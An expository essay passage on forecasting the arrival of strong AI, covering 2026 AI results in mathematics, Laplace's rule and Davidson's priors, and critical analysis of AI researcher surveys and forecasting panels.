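Open problems are a different kind of test, because every mathematician who has tried one has failed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes how quickly AI began solving them. In May 2026 an OpenAI model resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a set of points can be exactly one unit apart. In September the company solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and carries a million-dollar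 prize. *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?* (Awan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents took 88 hours and built on earlier human research. In October OpenAI released 706 significant results at once.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which starts from the sum

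*ζ*(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …

and extends to complex numbers *s* for which the sum itself has no finite value. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis states that every other zero has a real part of exactly 1/2. The positions of these zeros determine how closely a simple formula can estimate the number of primes below a given size.

Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean rather than as an ordinary paper. Lean is a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified the proof as correct the next day. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that its final theorem was the Riemann hypothesis as experts had already written it in Lean's standard library, and several separately written programs had checked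 the reasoning. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports his own checks, which found that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which Rubinstein also confirmed. His guide to the proof for human readers is 265 pages long and still unfinished.

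Alpöge's part was to choose the direction. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the announcement, in which Alpöge explains that he had been trying to combine two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting. He found the corresponding situation for the real problem, and from there Claude "began to leave me in awe". Claude suggested one crucial step, the length of a chain of constructions at the center of the argument. Alpöge wrote that he had little mastery of some of the mathematics and had not yet fully absorbed the proof. The work took about six weeks.

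A very good mathematician and an AI therefore produced the proof together, and nobody knows how either would have done alone. Chess went through a similar period after Deep Blue's victory, when for years a team of a human and a computer could beat either one playing alone. By AI Impacts' standard, which compares machines with people, machines may not have quite finished crossing the human range in research mathematics.

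### Width and pace

AI has improved remarkably quickly at mathematics. In 2023 GPT-4 scored below 50% on the mathematics section of the test by Hendrycks and colleagues. Less than four years later, AI had contributed most of a proof that mathematicians had been seeking since 1859. By comparison, chess programs took 49 years to get from beginner to champion.

How long machines take to cross the human range depends on how wide the range is and how fast they improve. In mathematics they improved extremely fast. A narrower range can't explain why mathematics took less time than chess, because mathematical ability also varies widely. AI Impacts cites one year of the Putnam competition, a contest for university students, in which a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. Yudkowsky's diagram could therefore be wrong about the width of the range and still lead to the right forecast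 of a quick crossing. The decades that chess took are likewise a poor guide to how long AI will need for law or management, unless progress there is as slow as it was in chess.

Each of these crossings was also limited to one kind of task. Deep Blue could play only chess, and DeepMind built its 2024 olympiad systems specifically for mathematics. Claude is much more general, so its success is stronger evidence about other fields, but people disagree about how much stronger. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the same methods to make AI very good at anything people can test conclusively, including the work of improving AI. Williams thinks models that can solve the hardest problems in mathematics may still struggle to plan a wedding. Both could be right, because a computer can check a proof within hours, but nobody can really test a wedding plan until the wedding takes place.

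## Whether arrival can be forecast at all, and what base rates suggest

Machines took decades to cross the human range at some tasks and a few years at others. This variation raises the question of whether anyone can forecast when they will match people at everything else, and some writers have argued that nobody can.

### Predicting knowledge before anyone has it

The philosopher Karl Popper made a famous argument of this kind in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He was attacking theories, such as Marxism, that claim to foresee the course of history. In outline:

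1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the course of history.

*Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog post about Popper's argument, quotes his claim to have shown "for strictly logical reasons" that we cannot. The logical part is his second premise, that we cannot predict the future growth of knowledge. Anyone who could state today exactly what scientists will discover in 2035 would already have made the discovery. Building strong AI probably requires discoveries that nobody has made yet, so the argument seems to apply.

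The second premise holds for the content of a discovery but not for its timing. In 2020 nobody could have written out a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but a mathematician could have given a 5% chance that someone would find one by 2030 without contradicting herself. Similarly, an insurer can estimate how many houses in a city will burn down next year without knowing which ones. Popper's argument does count against a forecaster who claims to know exactly what remains to be discovered and how long each piece will take.

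### Forecasts that change the outcome

Popper also noticed that a prediction can influence the event it concerns, and he called this the Oedipus effect. In their review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues call it reflexivity and give Moore's law as an example. Gordon Moore observed that the number of components on a computer chip was doubling at a regular pace. Chip companies began to plan around that pace, and Moore later called his law "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because everyone believed that a company that didn't keep up with it would fall behind. A forecast that strong AI is near could similarly bring it nearer by attracting money and researchers. It could also provoke regulation that delays it.

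A forecaster can often allow for her own influence. Suppose strong AI would have a 40% chance of arriving by 2040 if Ruth published no forecast, and each 10 percentage points in her published forecast adds 2 points to that chance by attracting investment. If she publishes 40%, the true chance becomes 48%, so her forecast is too low. To be right after publication, her forecast *F* must satisfy *F* = 0.40 + 0.2*F*, which gives 50%.

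This fails if the response is abrupt. Suppose a government bans the research whenever Ruth's figure goes above 50%, and the chance of arrival is 60% without a ban and 5% with one. Then no single figure would be right, but she could still publish both figures, each with its condition. Sarma and colleagues also recommend conditional forecasts, but their reason is that a bare probability doesn't help officials see what their own decisions would change.

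### No fire alarm

*There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) makes a more practical argument from the history of technology. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and the two of them flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Both men knew as much about their problems as anyone alive. Yudkowsky argues that a breakthrough comes when the best-informed team is ready, so an ordinary researcher's sense of how hard the problem is provides only weak evidence about the date.

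Researchers also tend to judge the difficulty of building AGI by the tools they have. Yudkowsky estimated in 2017 that one graduate student could do in a week anything the whole field could have done with neural networks about five years earlier. At a conference, most members of a panel of famous AI researchers agreed that AGI was far off. Yudkowsky asked the panel to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two tentatively answered, one of them suggesting unloading a dishwasher without breaking anything. He concluded that the panel's talk of distant AGI wasn't based on any model of progress.

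Yudkowsky's "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" refers to a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Five of eight groups of three didn't react, even when the smoke made them cough. A student alone responded 75% of the time, but a student sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky thinks people hold back because they are afraid of looking foolish, and that a fire alarm helps mainly by letting everyone know that everyone else has heard it. He predicted that AI would have no equivalent. When Deep Blue beat Kasparov, people learned partly that AI had advanced and partly that chess needed less general intelligence than they had supposed. Skeptics can explain away any achievement short of AGI by saying that it also needed less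 general intelligence than people had supposed.

That prediction has held up well. He imagined skeptics pointing out, shortly before AGI arrived, that no AI could write a computer science paper or hold a sensible conversation. AI can now do both, and experts looking at the same systems still disagree about whether AGI is here, close or distant. But he also expected people to be too embarrassed to say AGI might be ten years off until very soon before it came. Leaders of the main AI companies have been saying so for years, so either AGI is very close or he overestimated how embarrassed people would be.

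Grace (2021) doubts that fire alarms work this way even for fires. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with actors stayed in the room even though an alarm was also ringing. She thinks society usually responds to danger because evidence slowly accumulates and a few people risk embarrassment by speaking early. A reader of *Beyond fire alarms*, the forum version of her essay, replied that even if alarms are as rare as she claims, their absence could still be very harmful. This dispute is about when people should act, and neither position rules out giving a probability for strong AI's arrival.

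The stories about Wright and Fermi bear more directly on forecasting, but Yudkowsky chose them because the experts were wrong. Two cases chosen that way can't show how often experts are wrong, and he grants that people also said "fifty years" when flight really was decades away. A forecast can also be correct even if the event comes as a surprise. One reader of his essay gives the example of rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. Before every roll, including the last, the correct forecast is that it will take 20 more rolls on average.

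Wright and Fermi did worse than the die roller because they were confident of a long delay. If experts say "fifty years" whether a breakthrough is two years away or sixty, a forecaster learns nothing from their estimate and needs another starting point. The simplest one uses only how long people have been trying.

### Laplace's rule

In the eighteenth century, Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how likely something is to happen next time if it has failed to happen on every occasion so far. Suppose each year of AI research has the same unknown chance, *p*, of producing strong AI. Laplace's method treats every value of *p* from 0 to 1 as equally likely at the start. The probability of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so each failure makes the high values of *p* less believable. The chance of success next year is the average of *p*, with each value weighted by how well it accounts for the failures:

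∫₀¹ *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* ÷ ∫₀¹ (1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* = 1/((*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)) ÷ 1/(*n* + 1) = 1/(*n* + 2)

Zabell (1989) gives the general version, in which the chance of another success after *r* successes in *m* trials is (*r* + 1)/(*m* + 2).

AI became a field in 1956, at a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. Assuming that strong AI has not arrived by the end of 2026, there have been 70 yearly failures, so the chance for 2027 is 1/72, or about 1.4%. If 2027 fails too, the chance for 2028 is 1/73, and so on. The probability that all of the next twenty years fail is

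71/72 × 72/73 × … × 90/91 = 71/91

because every number between 71 and 91 cancels. That leaves a chance of 1 − 71/91, or about 22%, that strong AI arrives within twenty years. By the end of 2040 the chance is 14/85, or 16%, far below the 50% that Ruth and Omar both gave. The median is 71 years away, in 2097.

A trial can be a year, a doubling of the compute used to train the largest AI systems, or a year of one researcher's work. As a rough illustration, if compute doubled every two years until 2010 and has doubled every six months since, there have been 27 + 32 = 59 doublings. If the number of researchers doubles every ten years, the next twenty years will contain about three times as much research as all the years before them.

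| One trial | Failures so far | Trials in the next 20 years | Chance of arrival within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | 35 | 10 | 22% |
| One year | 70 | 20 | 22% |
| One month | 840 | 240 | 22% |
| A doubling of compute, if the recent pace continues | 59 | 40 | 40% |
| A doubling of compute, if the pace before 2010 returns | 59 | 10 | 14% |
| One researcher's work for one year | *R* | 3*R* | 75% |

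After so many failures, counting trials in months instead of years barely changes the forecast, but counting them in effort instead of time changes it a lot, because the world now puts effort into AI much faster than it used to. The rule can't determine which kind of trial is right. Forty more doublings would multiply compute about a trillion times, so it would be a mistake to treat the 40% as a plain extrapolation.

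The rule's worst fault is its starting point. Before any failures, *n* is 0 and the chance is 1/2, so a forecaster using it in 1956 would have given strong AI a 50% chance in the first year and 91% within ten. The choice of unit also matters at that stage, since counting monthly instead of yearly trials would have raised the ten-year figure to 99%. Sevilla and Erdil (2022) corrected the problem with units in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*. After *n* years without success, their version gives a chance of *m*/(*n* + *m*) for the next *m* years, whatever the unit. For the next twenty years that is 20/90, or 22% again. Their version is still too optimistic about the first few years. The forum post *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* recommends using experience with comparable events to choose a lower starting probability.

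### Davidson's estimate of 2021

Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, did this for AGI, which he defined as programs that can perform virtually any cognitive task as well as any human at no greater cost. A prior is a probability held before considering some further evidence. Davidson asked what someone should believe in 2021 if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and received only yearly updates on the amount of research and computing, along with the news that AGI still didn't exist.

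Davidson replaced Laplace's starting chance of 1/2 with 1/*N*. In the simplest version, the chance of success in the next year after *n* years of failure is 1/(*N* + *n*), and the chance of success within the first *N* − 1 years is 50%. If *N* is 100, fifty failures reduce the yearly chance to 1/150. Another setting controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. With other values of this setting, the same fifty failures could reduce the yearly chance to 1/600, which Davidson thought too large a change, or only to 1/105, which he thought too small.

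Everything then depends on *N*, which Davidson estimated from four reference classes, or groups of comparable cases.

| Reference class | Reasoning | Chance in the first year | His view of its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | He listed 11 successes, with a median time of 75 years. | Above 1/3000; 1/300 if cautious, 1/50 if optimistic | Most informative |
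| Transformative technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | If there are ten of these, fewer than one is likely to succeed in a decade. | Below 1/100 | Weakly informative |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Perhaps two have occurred in all of history. | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | AI Impacts found how often mathematicians resolved them. | About 1/170 | Least informative |

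Davidson settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central figure. With one trial per year from 1956, the central figure gave a 4% chance of AGI by 2036, compared with 20% under Laplace's rule. Defining trials by researchers' work raised the 4% to 8%, and defining them by compute raised it to 15%. Davidson combined the three approaches and assigned an initial 10% probability to AGI being impossible. His final estimates were 8% by 2036, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%, and 20% by 2100.

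Davidson called all four arguments fairly weak and said that a reasonable person could differ from him by a factor of three or more. His list of 11 technologies contains only successes, for example, so he had to guess how far to adjust for failures. But he concluded, without relying on the exact figures, that decades of failure are not strong evidence that AGI is far away, because anyone who expected the work to take centuries should not be surprised that seventy years have not been enough. In his framework, a forecaster could give AGI much less than a 5% chance of arriving by 2036 only if they would have considered it extremely difficult before the research began.

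A reader of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a forum post explaining the framework, called the framework "useless" because AGI research has no clear first trial, let alone one whose probability determines the rest. Davidson had anticipated part of this objection, arguing that the trials are only a way to construct a curve for the total effort AGI might require, and that the curve can be reasonable even if research doesn't consist of separate attempts. He also tried models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. Their probabilities were much lower in the early years, but after a few decades they were within a factor of two of his framework's. The reader is right that the curve's numbers come from judgment, and the formulas can make that judgment look more precise than it is.

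A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* thought Davidson's dates were too late, because far more people ask about the arrival of AI now than in 1956. If their number keeps growing exponentially until AI arrives, at least half of everyone who ever asks will do so during the last doubling. A person asking today should therefore expect arrival soon. But interest in AI has collapsed after earlier waves of excitement, and people at the peak of those waves could have made the same argument.

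### Why direct evidence should now count for more

Laplace's rule of succession is for someone who knows only the record of successes and failures. He used it to calculate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, then added that the chance is far greater for someone who understands what governs the days and seasons.

At the start of 2026, the Riemann hypothesis had gone 166 years without a proof, so Laplace's rule gave a chance of 1/168, or 0.6%, that one would appear that year. By the end of September, AI had resolved the unit distance conjecture and solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which was good reason to make the estimate much higher. The proof came in November. Events with a 0.6% chance do happen, so this doesn't refute the rule, but a forecaster who relied on it would have ignored the most useful evidence available. Davidson's figure of 1/170 for conjectures has the same weakness,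 because it describes a period when people did nearly all the work.

Davidson left out all evidence about how close AI was to AGI. In 2021 he thought this made his near-term probabilities too high, since the best systems were far less capable than AGI. Today's systems carry out long software projects and prove famous theorems, so the omitted evidence now supports higher probabilities.

How much the forecast changes depends on how strong the evidence is. For the twenty years after 2026, Davidson's central starting chance of 1/300 gives about a 5% chance of strong AI, and Laplace's rule gives 22%. If systems like today's are ten times more likely to exist in a world where strong AI arrives within those twenty years than in one where it doesn't, the odds of arrival become ten times greater, and the two forecasts rise to 35% and 74%. If such systems are a hundred times more likely, the forecasts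 rise to 84% and 97%, and the choice of prior matters much less. Nobody has measured this factor, and people who share a base rate can still disagree widely about it.

### How much anyone can check

Weighing the direct evidence takes good judgment, and Sarma and colleagues explain why it is hard to tell who has it. Their review should be read with some care because language models drafted most of it. The human researchers describe the process openly and say they checked every reference, but the review still contains mistakes. For example, it attaches the older definition of HLMI to the later survey. It is a useful guide to the literature, but the works it cites are safer sources for particular facts.

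Nobody has a record of forecasting strong AI itself, and Sarma and colleagues warn that people who forecast next year's test scores well may not forecast strong AI well. AI researchers usually have little practice at forecasting, and skilled forecasters usually know little about AI. No evidence shows how much weight each group deserves. Single teams or individuals built most of the influential models of AI progress, and independent researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce the results or find errors in the code.

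The review also considers whether the question makes sense, given that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to tell how much progress remains. Sarma and colleagues suggest that the field may be in what the philosopher Thomas Kuhn called a pre-paradigmatic state, in which researchers don't yet agree on what counts as evidence. The dispute over whether AGI has already arrived fits that description, and more data might not settle it. Forecasts of precise milestones avoid much of the problem.

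They rate specific dates as the least reliable kind of signal. They have more confidence in measured growth in compute and investment, and in the shift toward earlier dates across surveys, prediction markets and models. That shift deserves a lower rating than they give it, because they treat the methods as independent while also warning that forecasters and AI companies belong to the same social networks and can make the same mistakes. If ten forecasters move their dates after seeing the same test result, their agreement is closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

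## Surveys of AI researchers

Surveying AI researchers brings in what they know about how today's systems work and what those systems still can't do, which a base rate leaves out. Grace and colleagues think researchers' familiarity with the technology equips them to make educated guesses about its future, but add that their expertise is in AI research rather than forecasting. Surveys have collected such guesses since the early 1970s.

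### The early polls

In 1973 the AI researcher Donald Michie described a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. It asked how many years it would take to build computers with intelligence "at adult human level". *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) lists the answers on Michie's graph as 0% for five years, 1% for ten, 17% for twenty, 19% for fifty and 25% for more than fifty. These add up to only 62%, and would make more sense as numbers of people, since 62 of the 67 could plausibly have answered the question. Either way, the median listed answer was fifty years, which implied 2022.

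The results of later polls depended heavily on who was asked. At a Dartmouth conference in 2006 for the field's fiftieth anniversary, 123 people estimated the earliest that machines could simulate every aspect of human intelligence. 41% chose "more than 50 years" and another 41% chose "never". Three years later, 21 people at a conference on AGI gave 2045 as the date by which a machine would have a 50% chance of doing research worthy of a Nobel Prize. The two polls asked different questions, but they also polled different groups, and most people who attend a conference on AGI think it can be built.

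Müller and Bostrom tried to survey a wider range of people in 2012 and 2013. They asked four groups for the years by which high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. Their definition required only that HLMI could do most professions as well as a typical human. The median answer for a 50% chance was 2040 overall, and 2050 among the 29 who replied out of the hundred most cited AI researchers. The often-quoted range of 2040 to 2050 comes from the group medians.

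Müller and Bostrom got replies from 170 of the 549 people they invited, but response rates varied widely among the four groups surveyed. People at two AGI-related conferences in Oxford, which Müller and Bostrom had helped to organize, made up 20% of those invited and 42% of those who answered. Their median was 2040, the earliest of the four groups. Members of the Greek association for AI, only 10% of whom replied, gave a median of 2050. The published medians also exclude anyone who ticked "never". For the 90% question, 28 of the 170 respondents did so, which means the reported median of 2075 is too early.

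The median respondent also gave a 75% chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within thirty years of HLMI's arrival, and a 10% chance that they would do so within two years. Among the most cited authors, these figures were 50% and 5%.

### The AI Impacts surveys

Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts have run the longest series of surveys, with almost identical questions each time. They write to every author they can find from a set of leading publication venues, rather than choosing experts or polling a conference. In 2016 and 2022 they used two machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 they added three more conferences and a journal, and wrote to about 20,000 people.

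| Answers given in | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI by | 50% chance of full automation of labor (FAOL) by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | More than 60 years after HLMI |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| Autumn 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

HLMI here has its stricter meaning, which covers every task. The forecast date for HLMI barely changed in the six years after 2016, then became 13 years earlier in about one year. The date for FAOL became 48 years earlier. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released between the last two surveys. Grace and colleagues found that the new venues had no notable effect on opinion, so researchers seem to have changed their minds.

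Researchers changed their forecasts for particular tasks much less than their forecasts for HLMI. Both surveys asked about the same 32 tasks, such as folding laundry, and the predicted dates moved earlier by an average of one year, though eleven moved later. Part of the difference is that researchers already expected most of the tasks within about ten years, which left less room for change. HLMI went from about 37 years away to 24, a drop of roughly a third. Even so, the year's news seems to have affected researchers' general expectations about AI more than their estimates for specific tasks.

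Forecasts of an early arrival changed less. The combined forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2029 in the 2022 survey and by 2027 in the 2023 survey. The 2023 forecast gave FAOL a 10% chance by 2037, slightly later than in the 2016 forecast.

AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the report in September 2026. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* calls this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, although AI Impacts' own 2023 survey had over a thousand more respondents. The report's full title describes advanced AI as "sooner than we thought", but at least one answer doesn't fit that description. Todd reports that the median date for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054, whereas the 2023 forecast was 27 years, or 2050. The two dates may not come from the same calculation, and AI had already solved such a problem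 by the month the report came out, well before either date.

Researchers gave the 2024 answers 21 months before publication, and the much-quoted date of 2047 comes from answers that are more than three years old. Those answers predate AI agents that can do a day's software work and AI proofs of famous theorems, so it would be wrong to describe 2047 as what AI researchers currently expect.

### How thousands of answers become one date

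The date 2047 comes from a curve fitted to the survey responses, not from the answers to any single question. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, and the researchers fitted a gamma distribution to them. This distribution has two adjustable numbers, one for the curve's shape and one for how far it stretches over time.

Suppose a researcher gives HLMI a 10% chance within 10 years, 25% within 20 and 70% within 50. The gamma curve with shape 2 and scale 20 years is

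*F*(*t*) = 1 − (1 + *t*/20) × e^(−*t*/20)

where *t* is the number of years from now. It gives 9%, 26% and 71% for the three dates, which is very close. It reaches 50% after about 34 years, so that becomes this researcher's median, although nobody asked her for one. The curve also fills in the years beyond her last answer. It reaches 96% after a century and keeps rising toward 100%, whether or not she thinks there is a real chance that HLMI will never arrive. Omar, who left 20% for after 2100 or never, would find some of his doubt smoothed away.

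Finally, the researchers average the individual curves by taking the mean of their probabilities for each future year. The combined median is the year in which this mean reaches 50%.

### Fixed years and fixed probabilities

A forecaster with a settled view would give the same probability curve whether a survey asked for probabilities or for years. For example, someone who gives strong AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040 would also answer 2040 when asked for the year by which the chance is 50%.

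AI Impacts tests whether the form of a question changes researchers' forecasts by randomly assigning each researcher to one of two versions of its survey. In one, they estimate the probability of reaching a milestone within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. In the other, they estimate how many years it will take for the probability to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. In 2023, researchers given fixed probabilities estimated a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2040, 17 years away, while those given fixed years estimated a 50% chance by 2057, 34 years away.

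The earlier surveys showed the same pattern. One plausible explanation is that someone with no firm opinion who sees 10, 20 and 50 years may assume that these cover the sensible range, and so give a small probability to the first and a large one only to the last. Nobody knows which version of the question gives more accurate answers, so it is reasonable that AI Impacts weights them equally, which gives 2047. A different weighting could have given almost any year between 2040 and 2057.

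This 17-year difference is larger than the 13-year shift between 2022 and 2023 that drew so much attention. The shift is still real, because both years' figures combined the two versions of the question. Even the longer of the two 2023 answers, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 answer of 37 years. A question's wording can distort every survey by a similar amount and leave the change between surveys roughly intact.

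### Tasks and occupations

The difference between high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) is far bigger. The 2023 respondents put FAOL 69 years after HLMI, though the two should arrive at nearly the same time.

AI Impacts puts most of its questions to random subsets of respondents, and 1,714 people answered about HLMI and 774 about FAOL. With groups this large, chance differences between the groups are very unlikely to explain a gap of decades, and all three surveys found a gap of more than sixty years.

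Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap, but they suggest several possible causes. Only the HLMI question tells people to assume that science continues without major disruption. That could explain some of the gap, but it could explain most of it only if researchers thought such a disruption very likely. Respondents may also have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". Or they may have pictured employers replacing their staff, despite the instruction to ignore adoption.

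The questions asked before FAOL may matter more. Respondents first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate may well give a later date for all jobs than someone who is asked about "every task" in the abstract. The most common category of answer was computing and mathematics, with 91 responses, followed by the sciences with 77, so many AI researchers apparently expect work like their own to be automated later than most other work.

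If this explanation is right, the later date might be more carefully considered, because it comes from people who had thought about actual jobs. It might equally be too late, because they had just been told to look for the job that would be hardest to automate. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would have to ask some respondents about occupations in general first.

Zvi Mowshowitz headed his commentary *AI Impacts Survey* "A Very Large Survey Full of Contradictions", and he is right about this one. A gap of some 70 years between nearly equivalent milestones is strong evidence that most respondents had no settled forecast and formed one when asked, influenced partly by the wording of the question. The dates 2047 and 2116 are therefore weak evidence for when either milestone will arrive. The responses can still be good evidence that expectations moved earlier between 2022 and 2023,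 since the forecasts for both milestones did.

### Who answers

Critics often object that people who reply to a survey about advanced AI are likely to be those who take it most seriously. In 2023, 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted answered at least one question. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace argues that this rate is normal or good for a survey of this kind. She cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, but the expected rate for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations was about 10%. A larger survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues had a response rate of 4%.

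Grace's account of how her team tried to limit nonresponse bias is more useful than the response rate, which doesn't show whether the people who didn't respond think differently. The invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress. The team offered $50 and sent several reminders to encourage people without strong feelings about AI to take part. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few can have quit because they objected to the questions. On average, 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it. The question they skipped most, at 10%, was about when machines could replace AI researchers.

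Grace also compared some characteristics of people who did and didn't reply. Researchers whose first degree was from Asia were 84% as likely to take part as the average person invited, and those who did expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents. Correcting for this would make the combined date slightly earlier, so this bias is in the opposite direction from the one critics usually allege.

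In Grace's strongest check, respondents who had thought little or not at all about the effects of machines smarter than people gave a median probability of 5% for human extinction or a similar disaster, the same as the whole group. This is good evidence that worried researchers didn't create that result, but it doesn't directly test the dates, where the suspicion is that enthusiasts reply more often. Grace accepts that some bias from non-response is hard to remove, and suggests paying a few people much more than $50 to see whether those who are harder to persuade to take part give different answers.

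Sarma and colleagues note that surveys of this type may overrepresent people who are optimistic about the field's potential. Someone who thinks AI research has little potential is less likely to spend years writing papers about it. Even if all 20,000 authors had answered, the survey would have measured only the opinions of people who had committed their careers to AI.

### Whether the answers deserve any weight

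Critics also object that AI researchers have no valid way of predicting when strong AI will arrive, however many of them are surveyed. Many respondents had little practice at forecasting and hadn't followed the field for long. In the 2023 survey, the median respondent had worked in their area of AI for five years.

Grace largely accepts this. She writes that there is "little reason to think these forecasts are highly reliable", and that respondents disagree so much that the average respondent must be fairly inaccurate. She defends using the forecasts because governments have to guess about the future anyway. Deciding how quickly to regulate AI means guessing when it will become powerful, and she would rather base that decision on the stated guesses of thousands of informed people than on the unstated guess of whoever is in charge.

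Averaging many researchers' guesses works well when their errors are independent, because guesses that are too early offset guesses that are too late, but it doesn't remove errors that everyone shares. If the wording of a question pushes the typical answer 15 years too late, asking ten times as many people will give a more precise estimate that is still 15 years too late.

Tom Adamczewski reanalyzed the 2023 survey data for AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024) to see how much the results depended on choices made in the analysis, such as fitting gamma curves to the answers. He was highly confident that more flexible curves were an improvement, but they made a minimal difference to the combined forecast, so the choice of curve is a poor reason to dismiss the survey.

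The choice between mean and median matters more. Suppose three researchers give HLMI a 90%, 40% and 20% chance of arriving within twenty years. The mean is 50%, so AI Impacts' method puts the combined median exactly twenty years away. Taking the median probability for each year would give a later date, because the middle answer is only 40%. If the three had said 80%, 60% and 10%, the mean would still be 50%, but the median would be 60% and would give an earlier date. Unlike the median, the mean depends on how extreme the highest and lowest answers are. Adamczewski found that switching to the median changed the combined forecast a lot, but he had very low confidence that it was an improvement.

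He had moderate confidence in another proposal, to treat HLMI and FAOL as two ways of asking about the same event and pool the answers. The pooled median would fall between 2047 and 2116. This is better than quoting 2047 alone, which leaves out the answers of everyone who was asked about occupations. But pooling only makes sense if the two groups had the same event in mind, and some of Grace's explanations for the gap imply that they didn't. If "occupations" made people think of robots and "tasks" didn't, the pooled date wouldn't describe either milestone.

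Adamczewski was most confident about the simplest change, which is to show the range of individual answers next to the combined curve. The band of uncertainty around the combined forecast is narrower in the 2023 survey's graph than in the 2022 graph. Grace and colleagues explain that it narrowed only because more people took part, which made the average easier to estimate. Individual forecasts were still spread over a very wide range of dates, though a reader could easily mistake the narrower band for growing agreement. Researchers themselves seem to underestimate how much they disagree. Of the 671 who were asked how far they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date of HLMI, 44% answered "not much" and only 10% "a lot".

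## Forecasting panels, prediction platforms and financial markets

AI Impacts offered researchers $50 to answer its survey, whether their forecasts turned out right or wrong. Forecasting panels and prediction platforms give people more reason to be careful. Their organizers write down in advance what will settle each question, let forecasters revise their answers, and score the forecasts. Investors in financial markets also have a reason to be careful, because they lose money when they are wrong.

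Only some scoring rules give forecasters an incentive to report what they believe. One common rule sets the penalty as the square of the difference between the forecaster's probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose Ruth believes an event has a 30% chance. If she reports 30%, her average penalty is 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. If she reports 10%, it is 0.3 × 0.9² + 0.7 × 0.1² = 0.25. Any report other than 30% gives her a higher average penalty.

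EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms. The forecast probabilities generally matched how often events happened, though forecasts in some highly consequential areas were systematically biased. The forecasts covered events hours to years away, so the analysis can't show how well crowds forecast AGI decades ahead.

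### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began a monthly survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which it plans to run through 2028. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters, most of whom finished in the top 2% of a US government forecasting tournament, and about 1,400 members of the public.

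Experts receive $2,000 for a full year and spend a median of 44 minutes on each survey. Superforecasters receive $1,000 and spend about twice as long. When forecasting a quantity, such as a test score in 2030, panelists usually give a middle estimate and two other values, one they think the quantity has a 25% chance of falling below and one they think it has a 75% chance of falling below. They also explain their reasoning, and the institute awards prizes for accuracy and for the best explanations.

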